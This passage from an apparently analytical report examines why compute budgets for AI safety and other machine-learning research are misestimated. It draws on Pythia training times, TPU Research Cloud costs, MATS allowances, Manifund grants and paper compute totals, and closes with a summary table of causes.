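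The 18-day figure may also be wrong, because finishing in that time would require the four A100s to run at about 98% of their peak speed, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%. An error in the FLOP total is unlikely to explain this, since the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same total. Training on one machine avoids delays between machines, but that probably wouldn't be enough to reach 98%. At 50%, the run would take 35 days, or 142 GPU-days, and tuning would have saved only about a quarter of the original compute. The finding that specifications are too optimistic for ordinary settings doesn't depend on the 18-day figure.

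Other researchers have tried to predict training time by simulating the hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues cite an error rate of 8% for the most recent simulator and 20 to 40% for earlier ones. These errors are much smaller than a factor of six, but the earlier simulators needed the full cluster, and the most recent one doesn't yet support some common ways of speeding up training. For most groups, it would be easier to time a few hundred steps of their own code on their own data before writing a budget.

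### Free TPU time that came with a bill

An estimate can also fail by leaving out a small cost that researchers have to pay before they can use a much larger resource. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers TPUs (Google's own AI chips) for free. In the 2022 discussion of a shared cluster for alignment groups, one commenter thought many people left more than $50,000 a month of this TPU time unused because they couldn't pay for related services costing less than $500 a month.

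This is one commenter's account, with no source for either figure and no count of the people affected. Google's *FAQ* confirms that the TPUs are free but that participants pay for data storage and the virtual machines that control the TPUs, costs it calls "generally minimal". Both descriptions could be accurate, since $500 is 1% of $50,000 but a lot for a student without a grant. Google does not appear to publish how much of the time it lends goes unused.

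Interpretability researchers could easily spend more than $500 on storage. At a hypothetical $20 per terabyte per month, the 4.6 terabytes of activations in the earlier SAE example would cost $92 a month to store. The 110 terabytes that Gemma Scope needed for one place in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model would cost $2,200 a month.

Researchers may have had other reasons for not using the TPUs. Code written for GPUs often needs changes to run on TPUs, and Google lends the time only temporarily, so some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort. The $50,000 is also presumably a list price that few of them would have paid. Still, if the commenter was right, a funder who covered these bills could have let researchers use at least $100 of TPU time, at list price, for every dollar spent.

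### What grantees requested and what they spent

The clearest comparison of a budget with later spending in safety research comes from MATS, which allowed each person $1,000 a week in early 2026, or $12,000 over the 12 weeks. In *mats 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant reports that they and a teammate requested $3,000 on top of their joint $24,000. If they needed only that much, they went over budget by an eighth. The most expensive reinforcement learning projects cost more than $40,000 each, more than three times the standard $12,000.

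The participant had never used a GPU before the programme, spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas, and had to rerun some experiments after setting them up incorrectly. All of this is normal in research but hard to budget for.

MATS doubled the allowance to $2,000 a week for the next cohort. The participant said the aim was to encourage more ambitious projects, so MATS may not have thought the earlier figure was a mistake. The new rate comes to $24,000 per person over 12 weeks, which still wouldn't cover the most expensive projects.

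Manifund, a website where researchers post funding requests and donors explain their decisions, has several compute grants for safety research. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, McGrath asked for $10,000 for compute and raised $4,025. Nearly all of it came from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who said he had not "thought too hard about exactly how much compute this should reasonably take". Nanda gave less than McGrath wanted mainly because Google DeepMind might release similar autoencoders, and he offered to give more if the work needed it. McGrath planned to start with a small model and move to larger ones as money allowed, so the project could have used almost any amount. A donor later asked for an update, but McGrath does not appear to have replied.

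Thaman asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, mainly for compute but also for a modest salary, and raised $8,500. The donor described this as enough for the compute and a minimum salary. Neither published how the money was divided between compute and salary, or what Thaman eventually spent.

Manifund also lists $16,047 for compute for four MATS participants who wanted to scale up a new method before a conference deadline. The team later reported that the money had been critical for one table of results in their paper and had paid for further experiments, but did not say how much compute they had used.

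None of these grantees reported returning money or credits. This is only weak evidence that the grants were the right size, because researchers with leftover compute can usually think of another experiment to run.

### Why the estimates were wrong

Assuming ideal utilisation could cause larger errors in reinforcement learning than it did for Pythia. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix 1 to 10%. A group that assumed 40% for a reinforcement learning project could therefore underestimate its GPU-hours by a factor of 2 to 40.

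Most of the evidence on omitted repeats comes from papers that report compute for both their published runs and the whole project. These papers show how much too low an estimate based only on the published runs would be, though they don't compare earlier estimates with the compute later used. In *IADR* (2026), a paper on using neural networks to simulate moving surfaces, the listed runs took 284 GPU-hours and the whole project more than 2,900. Only 16 of the listed hours went to the paper's own method, and the rest went to the methods it was compared against. At the low end, *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) reports about 200 GPU-hours for its experiments and 300 for the whole project.

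The safety projects compared earlier used between about 1.1 and 5 times the compute of their final runs. Another project, the SAE study *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), spent about ten days on its reported experiments, using a machine with four RTX 3090s, and about a week on preliminary ones. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, most of the unreported compute went to more training runs of the same kind.

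Part of the range may be explained by how new the work was. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final training run for Moshi's language model, which was fairly standard, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had few precedents. A safety group applying a familiar method to a new model can probably budget much less for exploration than one inventing a method.

People also leave repeated testing out of their estimates. Pythia includes 154 saved versions of each model, and Hugging Face says that testing all of them may cost more than training did. Repeated testing can also be unnecessary, since a small share of HELM's examples gave nearly the same ranking as the full set.

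Poor records can make an estimate too high. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the durations of ten training runs add up to 105 hours, but the runs overlapped and apparently shared one GPU for about 11 hours. Adding up the durations would therefore overstate the compute by a factor of about nine. The paper gives no project total because complete records weren't available.

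Estimates that omit storage or staff can fall far below a project's real cost. McGrath's request included no pay, which surprised Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that a Pythia-1B run costs about $800 on A100s that the university owns. That figure is the price of the hardware spread over five years. It excludes electricity and administrators' time and assumes the machine is never idle. If the machine were idle half the time, the hardware cost alone would be $1,600 per run.

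An estimate with the right number of GPU-hours can still get the cost wrong, because prices vary. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The MATS participant found that Modal, a service that makes it easy to run many experiments at once, cost about 1.5 times as much as RunPod. They still recommended Modal because it saved so much time. For someone who took that advice, a budget based on RunPod's prices would be about a third too small.

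Finally, a newer model may take much more compute to train than an older one of the same size. OLMo-1B, a later open model, trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B. Someone who used Pythia-1B's training time to plan a replication of OLMo-1B would expect the run to take 18 days on four A100s, but it would take about 180.

| Cause | Case | Error in the estimate | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
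| Ideal utilisation | Pythia models, specifications against ordinary settings | 6 times too low on average | No |
| Copying untuned training | Pythia-1B, original cost against tuned cost | 2.7 times too high | No |
| Omitted repeats | *IADR*, published runs against whole project | More than 10 times too low | No |
| Omitted repeats | *Beyond a Bag of Features*, published runs against whole project | 1.7 times too low | Yes |
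| Omitted storage and machines | Free TPU time | Unknown, one commenter's account | Partly |
| Changed prices | RunPod's price against Modal's | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
| Changed models | OLMo-1B, planned from Pythia-1B | 10 times too low | No |
| Unknown mixture | Most expensive MATS projects against the allowance | More than 3 times too low | Yes |

Of these sources, only the MATS participant's post compares a compute budget set in advance for safety research with what people then spent. It gives rounded figures for a few people in one cohort, and the $12,000 was a standard allowance, not an estimate for a particular project. The Manifund grants have published requests but no published spending, and the safety papers have totals but no published budgets. Funders could fill this gap by asking every grantee, at the end of a project, to report GPU-hours, chip type and money spent next to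 the figures in the original application. Grantees who rented GPUs would already have most of this on their invoices.
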